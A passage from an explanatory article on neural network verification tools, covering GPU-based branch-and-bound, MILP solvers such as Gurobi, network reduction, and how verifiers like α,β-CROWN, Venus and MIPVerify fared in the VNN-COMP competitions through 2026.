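All the teams used only CPUs in 2020, but the three best tools in 2022 all ran on GPUs. Brix and colleagues attribute their success to combining GPUs with branch-and-bound. These verifiers split a query into many subproblems and bound them with operations that suit a GPU, instead of using a general solver to solve a linear program exactly at every node. Each bound may be looser, but the verifier can process many more subproblems in the same time. The largest networks also grew, from 855,600 parameters in 2020 to 138 million in 2022. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, the best verifiers can now handle robustness queries on networks with more than a million neurons.

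Leading tools still used MILP solvers in 2021. Five of the twelve entries that year used Gurobi, including α,β-CROWN, which followed MIPVerify's formulation to compute the tightest possible bounds for as many neurons as time allowed and used a faster GPU method for the rest. It needed Gurobi for four benchmarks, including the set of MNIST networks on which it beat Venus2 by 23 queries. Both tools relied on Gurobi there, but α,β-CROWN used it to compute bounds before searching on a GPU, while Venus2 used it for the final search.

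Other verifiers use MILP solvers for similar parts of the work. ERAN encoded some neurons exactly and relaxed the others, and its successor, MN-BaB, still offers a complete MILP encoding as one of several modes. A solver can also supply cuts for a search that runs outside it, as in the third row of the last table. Those cuts raised the share of proofs on the CIFAR-10 network by three percentage points but did not help on the MNIST one.

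The distinction between stable and unstable neurons has also remained useful outside MILP. In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023), Zhong, Wang and Khoo remove or merge the stable neurons before verification, which leaves a smaller network that behaves identically on the allowed inputs. On average, the reduced networks had about a tenth as many ReLUs. α,β-CROWN ran 1.5 times as fast on them, and VeriNet verified 26% more properties.

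### The tools in 2026

MIPVerify and Venus are now mainly research tools. MIPVerify's developers evidently kept updating it after publication, since its documentation recommends HiGHS, a solver that does not appear in the 2019 experiments. Venus's developers were still extending it in 2023, for the Boeing runway network. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) used Venus to check whether networks withstand geometric changes to an image. Its test networks included the two-layer and six-layer MNIST networks from the first competition.

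The competition was held in Lisbon in 2026 under much the same rules as in 2021 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers run every tool on Amazon machines, and the developers still choose the settings.
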